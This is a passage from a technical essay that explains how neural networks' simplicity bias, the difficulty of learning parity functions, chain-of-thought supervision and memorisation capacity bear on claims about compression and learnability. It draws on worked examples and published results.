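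Teney and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the bias to be harmful there, so their results don't show how common the problem is. Their measure of complexity also differs considerably from description length. "The shop is closed on Sundays" is a short rule, but its output jumps from one day to the next, so it counts as more complex than a gradual trend. Networks may therefore do worse on tabular data because of a preference for smooth functions, which can make a short rule harder to learn. This is a problem for claim 3 because the form that training prefers need not have the shortest description.

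### Shortcuts

The bias can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. "Green at the bottom means cow" fits the data perfectly and is much simpler than any description of a cow's shape. A network that learns this shortcut will misclassify a cow on a beach. The shortcut compresses the training data, as claim 3 predicts, but the developers wanted the network to recognize the animals themselves.

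In 2020, Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets to show that too strong a preference for simplicity can make networks fail on unfamiliar kinds of data and leave them vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors. Teney and colleagues later found that different activation functions can steer a network towards different features of the same images, so the shortcut a network learns depends partly on its architecture.

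A weaker bias can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the bias in CLIP, a family of much larger models that match images with text. They measured it as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image to its sensitivity to fine detail. In one model, smoothing the activation function raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, including photographs from wildlife cameras, but were less resistant to direct adversarial attacks.

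The two studies used very different data, which may explain why the result for unfamiliar images seems to contradict the earlier work. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to show how simple features can cause harm. In ordinary photographs, coarse patterns such as an animal's outline may be more reliable than fine texture, so a preference for them helps. If the coarse pattern is the grass under the cow, the same preference makes a network more likely to misclassify a cow on a beach. Adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training data would rule out this shortcut, because "green at the bottom" would no longer fit every cow.

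## Parity: a short rule that training struggles to find

Training a network on a parity function may find no rule, even though the correct one can be stated in a single sentence. Take a staircase light with three switches that is off when all three are down. Flipping any switch turns the light on or off, so the light is on when an odd number of switches are up.

Someone who can see only one or two of the switches learns nothing about whether the light is on. The three switches have eight settings, and the light is on in four of them. It is on in two of the four settings where the first switch is up, and in one of the two where the second is up as well. In a majority vote among three people, by contrast, each vote helps predict the result, because once one person has voted yes, the motion passes in three of the four remaining cases.

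Now suppose a wall has 50 switches. Flipping switch 3, 7 or 12 always turns the light on or off, and the other 47 do nothing. Every morning somebody sets all 50 at random, and a learner who may not touch them records their positions and whether the light is on. If the learner guesses that switches 3, 7 and 11 control the light, its prediction is right whenever switches 11 and 12 are in the same position, which is half the time. A guess with all three switches wrong is also right half the time, so the score doesn't show that the first guess had two switches correct.

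The same holds for any two different parities. Let x_i be −1 if switch i is up and 1 if it is down. The parity on a set S of switches is then the product of their values, χ_S(x), which is −1 when an odd number of them are up. Two parities are uncorrelated if the average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) over all settings is zero. The proof takes two lines:

1. A switch in both sets contributes x_i² = 1, so χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is the product of the values of the switches that belong to only one of the sets.
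2. If S and T differ, there is at least one such switch, and flipping it reverses the sign, so the positive and negative cases cancel.

### How little the gradient reveals

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for gradient descent. They choose the target h at random from the 2^d parities on d bits. For a network with parameters w, they then ask how much the gradient ∇F_h(w) varies from one target to another. They prove that the variance across targets satisfies

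E‖∇F_h(w) − average gradient‖² ≤ G²/2^d,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its parameters.

The reason is easiest to see when training minimises the squared error. The gradient for one parameter is then the average of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x), where p(x) is the network's output, h(x) is the target output and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with that parameter. The gradient depends on the target only through the average of h(x)·g(x), which is the correlation between h and g. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g². That total is spread over 2^d possible targets, so g's squared correlation with a typical target is tiny.

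With 30 bits there are about a billion targets, and the gradient for a typical one differs from the average gradient by at most about G/32,768. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so detecting a difference this small would take roughly a billion examples per step. With 100 bits the difference is at most about G/10^15, far below the usual rounding error in training. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't help unless G grows exponentially with the number of bits.

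Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on randomly chosen parities. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, although 3d/2 are enough to compute any parity on d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased. At around d = 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. A network of that size has 300 hidden units and needs only 45, so training failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

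A similar difficulty arises with continuous inputs. In 2016, Shamir studied targets that rise and fall like a wave along an unknown direction, with inputs drawn from a smooth distribution such as a bell curve. He proved that when the waves are short and the inputs have many dimensions, the gradient contains almost no information about the direction.

### Learning from averages

The bound is closely related to an older result about statistical queries, a model of learning that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over all examples, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, it could use a query to estimate how often the light is on when switch 5 is up. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average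 over examples.

As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, any one query has a correlation of more than τ with at most about 1/τ² possible parities. For the others, the learner may receive the same uninformative answer. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore rule out at most about 10,000 candidates per query, so it needs roughly 107,000 queries to find an arbitrary parity on 30 bits and more than 10^26 on 100 bits. Estimating each average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, so the 30-bit case again requires about a billion examples if each query uses fresh ones.

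This model doesn't cover every kind of gradient descent. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) points out that gradient descent on the full average, with some noise, is a statistical query method, but SGD with one example per step isn't. In 2021 Abbe and colleagues extended the limits to SGD with batches, under conditions on batch size and gradient precision. With tiny batches and very precise gradients, SGD can in principle use details of individual examples that an average would hide.

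### Enough data, but too much to search

In the wall-of-switches puzzle, 25 mornings of records are almost always enough to identify the right 3 switches. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 switches out of 50, and each morning's record contradicts a given wrong candidate with probability one half. After 25 records, an average of 19,599/2^25, or about 0.0006, wrong candidates remain, so the right answer is the only one left in all but about one case in 1,700. A computer can test 19,600 candidates almost instantly, so this small puzzle is also easy to solve by brute force.

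As the puzzles get larger, the data needed grows slowly, but the search grows very quickly. With 10 relevant switches out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 candidates. Ninety records are almost always enough to identify the right one, but a computer testing a billion candidates a second would need about 8 million years to try them all.

But nobody has to try them all, because there is a much faster method, Gaussian elimination. Let s_i be 1 if switch i controls the light and 0 if it doesn't. Each record then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three switches and the records are as follows:

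- Switches 1 and 2 up, light on: s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- Switches 2 and 3 up, light on: s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- All three up, light off: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so switches 1 and 3 control the light.

According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), solving m equations in d unknowns takes about md² operations. For 1,000 switches and 1,010 records, that is about a billion operations, which a computer can do in seconds. Elimination needs more records than the minimum of about 90, but it works no matter how many of the switches control the light.

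This doesn't contradict the lower bound for statistical queries, because elimination combines individual examples exactly and never takes an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes parity as the standard example of a problem that separates algorithms that use raw examples from those that use only averages. When a network fails on a noiseless parity, the rule is short, the data are sufficient and a fast algorithm exists, so the failure comes from how the network searches.

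### Wrong labels defeat elimination too

Elimination stops working if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the learner misrecords the light on 10% of mornings. Each equation is then right 90% of the time. But a sum of 20 equations is right only if an even number of them are wrong, which has a probability of (1 + 0.8^20)/2, or 50.6%. Elimination on a large problem sums many more than 20 equations, so its results are close to coin flips.

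The data still contain plenty of information. With 3 relevant switches out of 50 and 100 records, the right candidate agrees with about 90 records, while the chance that even one wrong candidate agrees with 75 or more is about half a percent. Someone who tried all 19,600 candidates would nearly always find the right one. With many more switches, trying them all becomes impossible, and nobody knows a fast alternative.

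Cryptographers rely on noisy parity being hard. The usual assumption, as *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) formulates it, is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random subset with a constant probability of success once the number of bits, d, is large enough. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call this assumption foundational for cryptography. The best-known general algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes slightly less than exponential time, about 2^(d/log d) up to constants. It remains a central open question whether noisy parity can be proved hard on typical instances by assuming that some other problem is hard on its worst ones.

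For the special case where only k of n bits matter and a small fraction η of labels is wrong, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* gives a method that takes about (ηn/k)^k steps, where earlier methods took at least (n/k)^(k/2). With 10,000 bits, 16 of them relevant, and 1% of labels wrong, this reduces the search from about 25^16 steps to about 6^16, ignoring constants. The number of steps still grows exponentially with k.

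A belief that a problem is hard can also be wrong. For decades, many computer scientists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. Neither result concerns noisy parity, but they show that a hardness assumption can fail in theory without making any practical problem easier.

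### Small parities and hidden progress

Networks do learn parities when few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. For most kinds of network, under every combination of the other settings they tried, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Transformers, and two-layer networks with barely enough units to compute the parity, did this only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck), where n is the total number of bits, k is the number of relevant bits and c is a small constant.

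This is consistent with the earlier failure at 30 bits, where there were far more possible targets. A subset chosen at random from 30 bits typically contains about 15 of them, and there are 155 million subsets of that size, compared with 4,060 subsets of three. With fewer possible targets, the gradient can carry more information about the right one. For 3 relevant bits out of 50, the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows the gradient to differ from the average by up to G/140, a difference that a moderate batch of examples can reveal.

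When a network trains on these small parities, its accuracy usually stays near 50%, no better than guessing, for most of the run, then rises quickly to 100%. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that SGD changes the parameters at random until it happens on the answer. They repeated the training a million times and no run finished early, whereas about 50 of a million random guesses among the 19,600 candidates would be right the first time. Runs that started from the same initial parameters also took similar times, even when they used different examples. And wider networks stopped getting faster beyond a certain point, whereas a random search would keep benefiting from more parallel guesses.

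They attribute this to the gradient being slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start. Suppose a single ReLU unit has all its weights equal to 1, so it is active when the sum of its input bits is positive. With a simple loss that rewards agreement between output and label, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y·x_i over the examples that activate the unit. The label y is a product of k input bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying by x_i cancels it and leaves a parity on k − 1 bits. Otherwise the result is a parity on k + 1 bits, which is usually less correlated with whether the unit is active.

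With five bits, two of them relevant, the average is 0.1875 for each relevant bit and −0.0625 for each of the others, so the first step raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest. A single ReLU unit can't compute the parity, but its weights already indicate which bits matter. In larger problems the difference is smaller, and finding the relevant bits this way takes about n^(k−1) examples, or on the order of 125,000 for 50 bits and k = 4.

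Barak and colleagues observed the progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew steadily while accuracy was still flat, and its growth distinguished training on a parity from training on noise. They also proved that a simplified network has an error rate of at least 49% for nearly all of its training. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks assumes special initial weights and very large batches, although even batches of one example worked in the experiments. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) notes that the network in that proof doesn't have to get wider as the number of input bits grows.

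When the networks trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples, they learned the parity long after they had memorised the examples. This delay, called grokking, also occurs in networks trained on modular addition.

With still more bits, the exponent got worse, so training times grew faster than the results on small problems had suggested. But SGD still learned when a constant fraction of the labels were wrong, which Gaussian elimination can't do on large problems. If noisy sparse parities are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe, every method needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Gradient descent would then be not much worse than the best possible method on small noisy parities.

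### One particular parity can be hard too

The lower bounds described so far show that any given method must fail on some parities, but not which ones. They therefore can't explain why networks also have trouble with a single fixed parity, such as the parity of all the input bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues even said that a parity fixed in advance isn't difficult, citing a recurrent network that can learn the parity of all its inputs.

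Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that it is difficult for a common type of network. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random initial weights and gradient descent with random noise added at each step. A network of this type can compute the parity of any set S with |S| + 1 hidden units. They measure success by the correlation between the network's output and the right answer, which is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for a useless one. Unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|, training almost certainly ends with a correlation smaller in size than

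exp(−|S|/18).

The proof starts from the same kind of correlation that helps with small parities. A unit whose weights are all equal can have a usable correlation with a parity of many bits, but if the weights are random, the correlation is almost always exponentially small in |S|. The gradient is then so weak that the added noise dominates, and the parameters drift almost as they would with no training signal.

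After a million steps, the theorem's guarantee is meaningful only for parities on at least about 250 bits, whereas real networks fail on much smaller ones. The theorem also assumes that the noise at each step has the same variance as the initial weights, which is more noise than ordinary training normally adds. The result explains the kind of failure people see, but doesn't predict when it will begin.

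No such theorem could cover every method, because a method that always returned the parity of all the bits would "learn" that target immediately. Shoshani and Shamir point out that earlier work implies a stronger result, that SGD can learn any parity if a sufficiently contrived architecture and initial parameters make the network carry out Gaussian elimination. Recurrent networks have a more natural advantage, because parity is a simple rule for them. They can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, applying the same small update to each new bit.

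### A surface with no traps can still be too flat

Parity shows that training can be hard even without local minima, which are a natural explanation for why training fails. People often picture training as walking downhill on a surface whose height is the network's error at each setting of its parameters. A local minimum is a hollow in that surface where the walk can get stuck even though there are lower points elsewhere.

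*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, simplified models in which small units combine their inputs by multiplication and pass the results up a tree. Such a network can compute a parity by combining bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum is a best possible solution, provided that no smaller parameters would give the same outputs. Training that starts from parameters with this property keeps it, at least in the idealised case of infinitely small steps.

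Yet the same networks can compute every parity, so the statistical query bound applies to them. The difficulty may come from saddle points, where the ground is level but a way down still exists. For the parity of all n bits, one saddle point is the setting where every entry in every unit is ½. Furman and colleagues show that within a small distance r of this point, the error can fall by at most

C·r^(n/2 + 1)

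for some constant C. With 64 bits the power is 33, so at r = 0.1 the possible improvement is at most C × 10^−33. A downhill path exists, but it is so nearly level that gradient descent could take an enormous number of steps to follow it.

The paper describes the network at this saddle point as having "halfway" learned the parity, but the network there gives each answer a probability of one half on every input, so it predicts no better than chance. The proof also requires a squared-error loss and a tree-shaped network, and the paper shows that bad local minima can appear without these conditions. Ordinary neural networks may therefore have both bad local minima and flat regions.

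### What parity means for the four claims

Parity is still compressible despite these results. An agent in an environment governed by a parity could easily store the rule, as claim 2 requires, but gradient descent could still fail to find it. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule is learnable, even when the rule also takes little computation.

How much this weakens claim 3 depends on how often real tasks contain such rules. Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language processing and writing programs include searches that resemble parity. Most of the hardness results also assume uniformly random inputs and a learner that sees only the final answer, so training that supplies intermediate steps can make parity easy to learn. An agent that is allowed to touch the 50 switches can also avoid the difficulty by flipping them one at a time and watching the light.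 After 50 flips, it will know exactly which ones matter.

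## How intermediate steps and tools make hard rules learnable

Parity is hard to learn from final answers because a partly correct guess scores no better than a wrong one. It becomes easier to learn if the learner also sees the running result after each relevant bit. Suppose 8 of 16 switches control a light, and someone who knows which 8 goes through them in order. Each running result depends on only two bits, the previous result (0 at the start) and the next switch. It is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the switch positions are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means up, the running results are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last result is 0, so the light is off.

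The running results also show which switches matter. The result changes when the switch just added is up and stays the same when it is down. For each step, the learner can therefore search its records for the switch whose position always fits this pattern. With 16 candidates for each of eight steps, it has 128 possibilities to check, compared with 12,870 ways to choose 8 switches out of 16. It can also learn each step without knowing the others.

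### What the theorems assume about supervision

Researchers call written steps of this kind a chain of thought. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) arrange the steps as a tree, combining the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. In the example, the four pairs give 1, 0, 0, 1, the next level gives 1, 1, and the last gives 0. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity of k out of d bits in one step of gradient descent if the number of examples grows slightly faster than d². Training uses teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier results instead of its own.

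One training step is enough because the right pair of values always predicts the next result, while any other pair is almost uncorrelated with it. With 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, the last reasoning step has the most candidates, 4,371 pairs. A network trained only on final answers would have to find the right subset of bits among about 1.8 × 10^18. But much of the solution is built into the network that the theorem describes. The component that computes the parity of two bits is fixed in advance, so the network only has to learn which values to combine.

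Without teacher forcing, an early mistake spoils every later step. Kim and Suzuki prove that a filter can prevent this by blanking out later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The network then learns the tree one level at a time, in five updates for 32 relevant bits. The training error still includes every intermediate result, so this method needs as much supervision as teacher forcing.

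One test used 100,000 examples, each with 64 bits, 32 of which were relevant. A network trained only on answers learned nothing. A network trained on the intermediate steps, but without teacher forcing or the filter, improved on the steps but never on the final answer. Networks trained on the steps with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem.

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) consider the parity of all T input bits, so the learner doesn't have to find a hidden subset. They prove an upper limit on the error that grows in proportion to T if training includes the running results, and exponentially with T if it doesn't. The limit applies to an idealised learner that finds a solution with small parameters and low sharpness, meaning that slight changes to the parameters barely increase the error. They don't prove that gradient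 descent is such a learner, but the trained networks in their experiments, on functions built from parities of up to five bits, were far less sharp than the theorem requires. Because the exponential result is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that learning from answers alone fails. The evidence for that comes from the lower bounds on gradient methods.

A network can solve parity without training on it. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on an easier task, which amounts to checking whether a string of a's and b's begins and ends with the same letter. Comparing two letters is the same operation as one step of parity, so applying the trained network repeatedly, using a procedure the researchers supplied, gives the parity of a whole string.

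### Moving the steps inside the network

Writing out every step makes a network slower to use. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn with written steps and later do without them. The network has one layer for each level of the tree. Training first shows it all the intermediate results, then blanks out the lowest level, so that the first layer has to compute those results internally. The higher levels are then blanked out one at a time in the same way. By the end, the network gives the answer in one pass from the input bits alone.

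In a test by Huang and colleagues, a four-layer network learned a parity on 16 of 30 bits with 100% accuracy, and each layer drew on the correct pairs of values. Networks that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained on answers alone had failed on problems of about this size. A network can therefore store and quickly compute a rule that it probably would not have learned from answers alone. However, Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer handled which level of the tree, so their network received the structure of the solution as well as the worked steps.

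Hiding steps before the network can compute them makes learning much harder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Chain Of Thought Compression* that if the next visible result depends jointly on r of m earlier values, the useful part of the gradient shrinks as 1/m^r and the number of examples needed grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). Hiding one level of the tree of steps raises r from 2 to 4. For m = 30, the number of examples needed rises from about 900 to 729 million, ignoring constants. They avoid the problem by training the network's internal states to match the written steps they replace. On logic puzzles phrased in ordinary language, this method performed about as well as written steps and was 54 times faster.

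### Learning with less help

In reinforcement learning, a language model can write its own steps and receive a reward when the result is correct. But if it has an even chance of getting each of 16 steps right, only one attempt in 65,536 earns the reward. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, make rewards more frequent by showing the model the beginning of a worked solution and asking it to finish. They show less of that solution next time if the model usually succeeds and more if it usually fails.

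One experiment used a chain of 16 parities, where each result depended on the previous one, the next input bit and a bit the model could choose freely. A one-billion-parameter model learned the task from 1,024 examples in under 700 training iterations. With ordinary training on the same solutions followed by standard reinforcement learning, the model failed to learn the task and earned only the small reward for using the right format.

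The method also helped with school mathematics problems. A model of the same size solved 39.2% of a standard set, compared with 7.9% after reinforcement learning alone and 36.7% after training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The method did not help models that could already solve nearly all the training problems. Every training problem still needs a complete solution, even though the model sees less of it as it improves.

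Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, train a network without worked solutions. The network feeds its internal state back in as an extra input, which gives it a step of computation whose content nobody specifies. Training follows a curriculum of problems from easy to hard. For a parity, only the first bit varies at the start, then the first two, and so on. The network gets one more internal step each time. With 20 bits, 10 of them relevant, accuracy stayed almost perfect through all 20 phases. With the same curriculum but no internal steps, accuracy fell steadily as more bits began to vary.

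They also tested the method on two separate tree-shaped graphs of 20 points each, where the network had to identify which of two points was connected to a given start. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing either the internal steps or the curriculum reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. Another method, which specified what each internal step should represent, eventually became just as accurate but needed 132 passes through the data to reach 95%, compared with 51 for the first method.

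The curriculum still supplies much of the information that worked steps would. When only the first five bits vary, the correct answer is the parity of the relevant bits among those five, which is the running result at that point. The network therefore receives the intermediate results as answers to easier problems, in an order that people chose. The supporting theorem covers only one step of gradient descent and assumes that the latest internal state already encodes the previous running result perfectly.

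### Teachers who use different orders

Eight switches can be added up in 40,320 orders, all of which give correct steps and the same final answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) reports that if every example follows the same order, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits. If the order varies, the third step can refer to different switches in different examples, so the learner can't match steps to switches one by one.

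The learner can still count how often the running result changes. In the earlier example, starting from 0, the result changes four times in any order because four of the relevant switches are up. Only the relevant switches are correlated with this count, so the learner can identify them. This takes up to about k times as many examples for k relevant bits, and Joshi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better when the orders are random. Transformers trained on randomly ordered steps also reached 100% accuracy, even when half of the bits were relevant.

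Counting the changes still identifies the switches from a moderate number of examples when the teachers make mistakes, even if so many steps are wrong that the final answers are close to coin flips.

Mixing explanations from different teachers can do more harm with other rules. Joshi and colleagues study rules that repeatedly apply a weighted vote to the preceding bits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient method can learn all such rules from a mixture of correct explanations, even though the rules are easy to learn from any single teacher's explanations. Two teachers are enough if they explain different questions and it is hard to learn which teacher explains which questions.

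### What an agent can do that its network can't

In all these experiments, the network has to store the rule in its parameters, but an agent can also store a rule in a program. A language model that can run code could write a program for Gaussian elimination, which quickly finds even a large parity if the records contain no errors. The model's parameters would stay the same, and it still couldn't predict the light without the program or its output.

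Whether a system can learn a parity may therefore depend on whether "system" means the network or the whole agent. Claim 2, about limited memory, applies to both, because a stored program takes up memory just as parameters do. Claim 3 is about what training finds, so a rule that the agent works out later by running code isn't evidence for Claim 3. Someone who looked only in the network's parameters would miss that rule.

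Language models already look for hidden rules by writing code. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model observes another agent's behaviour and writes many Python programs that might explain it. The paper favours concise programs, citing Solomonoff's theory. It assumes that the observed agent switches between a limited number of internal states according to fixed rules, and this assumption guides what kind of program the language model looks for.

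*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies a similar method to puzzles with coloured grids. Gemini models edit a reference program until it reproduces a person's or machine's answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells can be wrong. A match shows that the program could explain the answer, but a different rule could have produced the same grid.

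### Who finds the steps

Writing out the steps of a parity requires knowing which bits matter, so when a network learns from worked steps, a person or another program has already found those bits. A language model that writes an elimination program also relies on earlier work, because the method is in textbooks. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models a similar situation, in which a network first trains on text that shows the steps for some parity examples but only the answer for others, and then trains with reinforcement learning.

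A system that isn't given the structure has to search for it. One agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a game about discovering a hidden rule, goes through candidate programs in order of size and checks each against all the examples. The number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, so this is practical only for rules that are short in the language used. Here, the designers had built the language from the same concepts that generated the rules. A language model can skip most candidates by proposing plausible ones, but it learns what is plausible largely from programs that people have written.

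Reinforcement learning finds correct steps by trial and error. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* that a suitable curriculum can reduce the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial. Suppose each of eight steps has 20 equally likely options. Finding the whole sequence at once takes about 26 billion attempts on average, but finding the steps one at a time takes about 160. The reduction requires a model that already gives each correct step a reasonable chance, and a reward for solving shorter versions of the problem. The final answer to a parity problem doesn't provide such a reward, because it doesn't show whether the first few steps were right.

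## Random labels and arbitrary facts: what can only be memorised

A parity has a short rule, which worked steps or a suitable program can reveal. Labels picked by rolling a die have no such rule, so a network can memorise the ones it has seen but can only guess the others.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. They gave every training photograph a random label, then trained ordinary image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but on new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

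The networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the labels. A random choice among ten categories carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the labels of all 50,000 training photographs come to about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, and the networks had far more parameters than there were photographs.

The random-label experiment undermined a then-plausible explanation of why networks generalise, which was that training effectively restricts them to simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a learner restricted in this way would have failed on the random labels even during training. The networks' simplicity bias is therefore only a preference among functions that fit the data, and it doesn't stop them from fitting data that have no simple explanation.

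Training goes differently on real data than on noise. Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on mixtures of the two and found that the networks learned simple patterns before memorising the noise. Some techniques that restrain training also hindered memorisation of noise more than they hindered learning from real data.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses gradients to explain why networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pictures of a seven have wrong labels, scattered among the other nine digits. The 900 correct examples push the parameters in much the same direction, while the wrong ones push in different directions and partly cancel out. The wrong labels start to matter only once the network gets most of the correct examples right and those examples contribute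 little error.

Networks don't always learn patterns before they memorise. The network that learned modular addition memorised its training sums first and learned the rule much later, so patterns probably come first only when they are easy for the network to learn.

Networks can also learn something useful from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on randomly labelled photographs, then on new photographs with real labels. The first stage helped the second under some settings and hurt it under others. Photographs contain edges and shapes whatever their labels, so the networks still had structure to learn. The harm came from the later layers, which had become specialised during the first stage.

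### Counting the bits a network retains

A language model that correctly completes "2^100 =" may have memorised the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) trained transformers on random strings to rule out calculation. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704.

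The higher the probability a trained network gives to the tokens of a string, the fewer bits the string takes to encode. For N strings, the number of bits the network has retained is

704N − (total bits needed to encode the strings using the network).

For example, if a 64-token string contains 704 bits and the network gives each token a probability of one half, the string takes 64 bits to encode, so the network has retained the other 640.

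Morris and colleagues trained networks of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes. The number of bits a network memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau, which they took as the network's capacity. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorisation. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the parameters that store the most.

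Allen-Zhu and Li had found a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measures how many facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) a network can store. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this figure. At that rate, a network with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

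The difference is probably due partly to how often a network sees each item. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the figure of 2 bits applies when a network sees each fact 1,000 times, and it falls to 1 bit at 100 exposures. Most networks in the random-string experiments saw each string many more times than that. When Morris and colleagues used 8 million strings, the network saw each only about 256 times and retained little more than half as much as with smaller sets. The material also differed, and storing a fact in a usable form may take more capacity than storing a string.

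Measurements from 2026 vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers trained on random labels and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model and train separately. The best language-model adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, and might have stored more with longer training or more data. All these results are within a factor of five of one another, but no single figure seems to hold for every network and training method.

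Limited capacity may also push networks towards learning rules. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, the networks retained less about each passage and began to do better on new ones. One theory is that a network that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples. This would support claim 3, that training tends to find the compressed form, at least when data are plentiful. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the network that learned modular addition found the rule even though its training sums contained only about 26,000 bits, which even a very small network could memorise.

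### A million birthdays

If all 365 dates are equally likely, a birthday carries log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits. The birthdays of a million people carry about 8.5 million bits, and since they follow no pattern, no method can compress them much further. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, so the birthdays would take up about 0.4% of its capacity, or 1.1% at the lowest measured rate of 0.78 bits per parameter.

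The network also has to distinguish these million people from everyone else, or it will give dates for strangers. Mistaking at most 1% of unknown names for known ones takes at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per known name. This brings the total to about 15 million bits, still less than 1% of the network's capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

Larger collections are harder to memorise. The birthdays of 8 billion people take 68 billion bits, enough to fill a network of 34 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a free online database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A network can't derive such facts from a rule, so the paper uses a model's factual knowledge to estimate its parameter count when the developer hasn't disclosed it.

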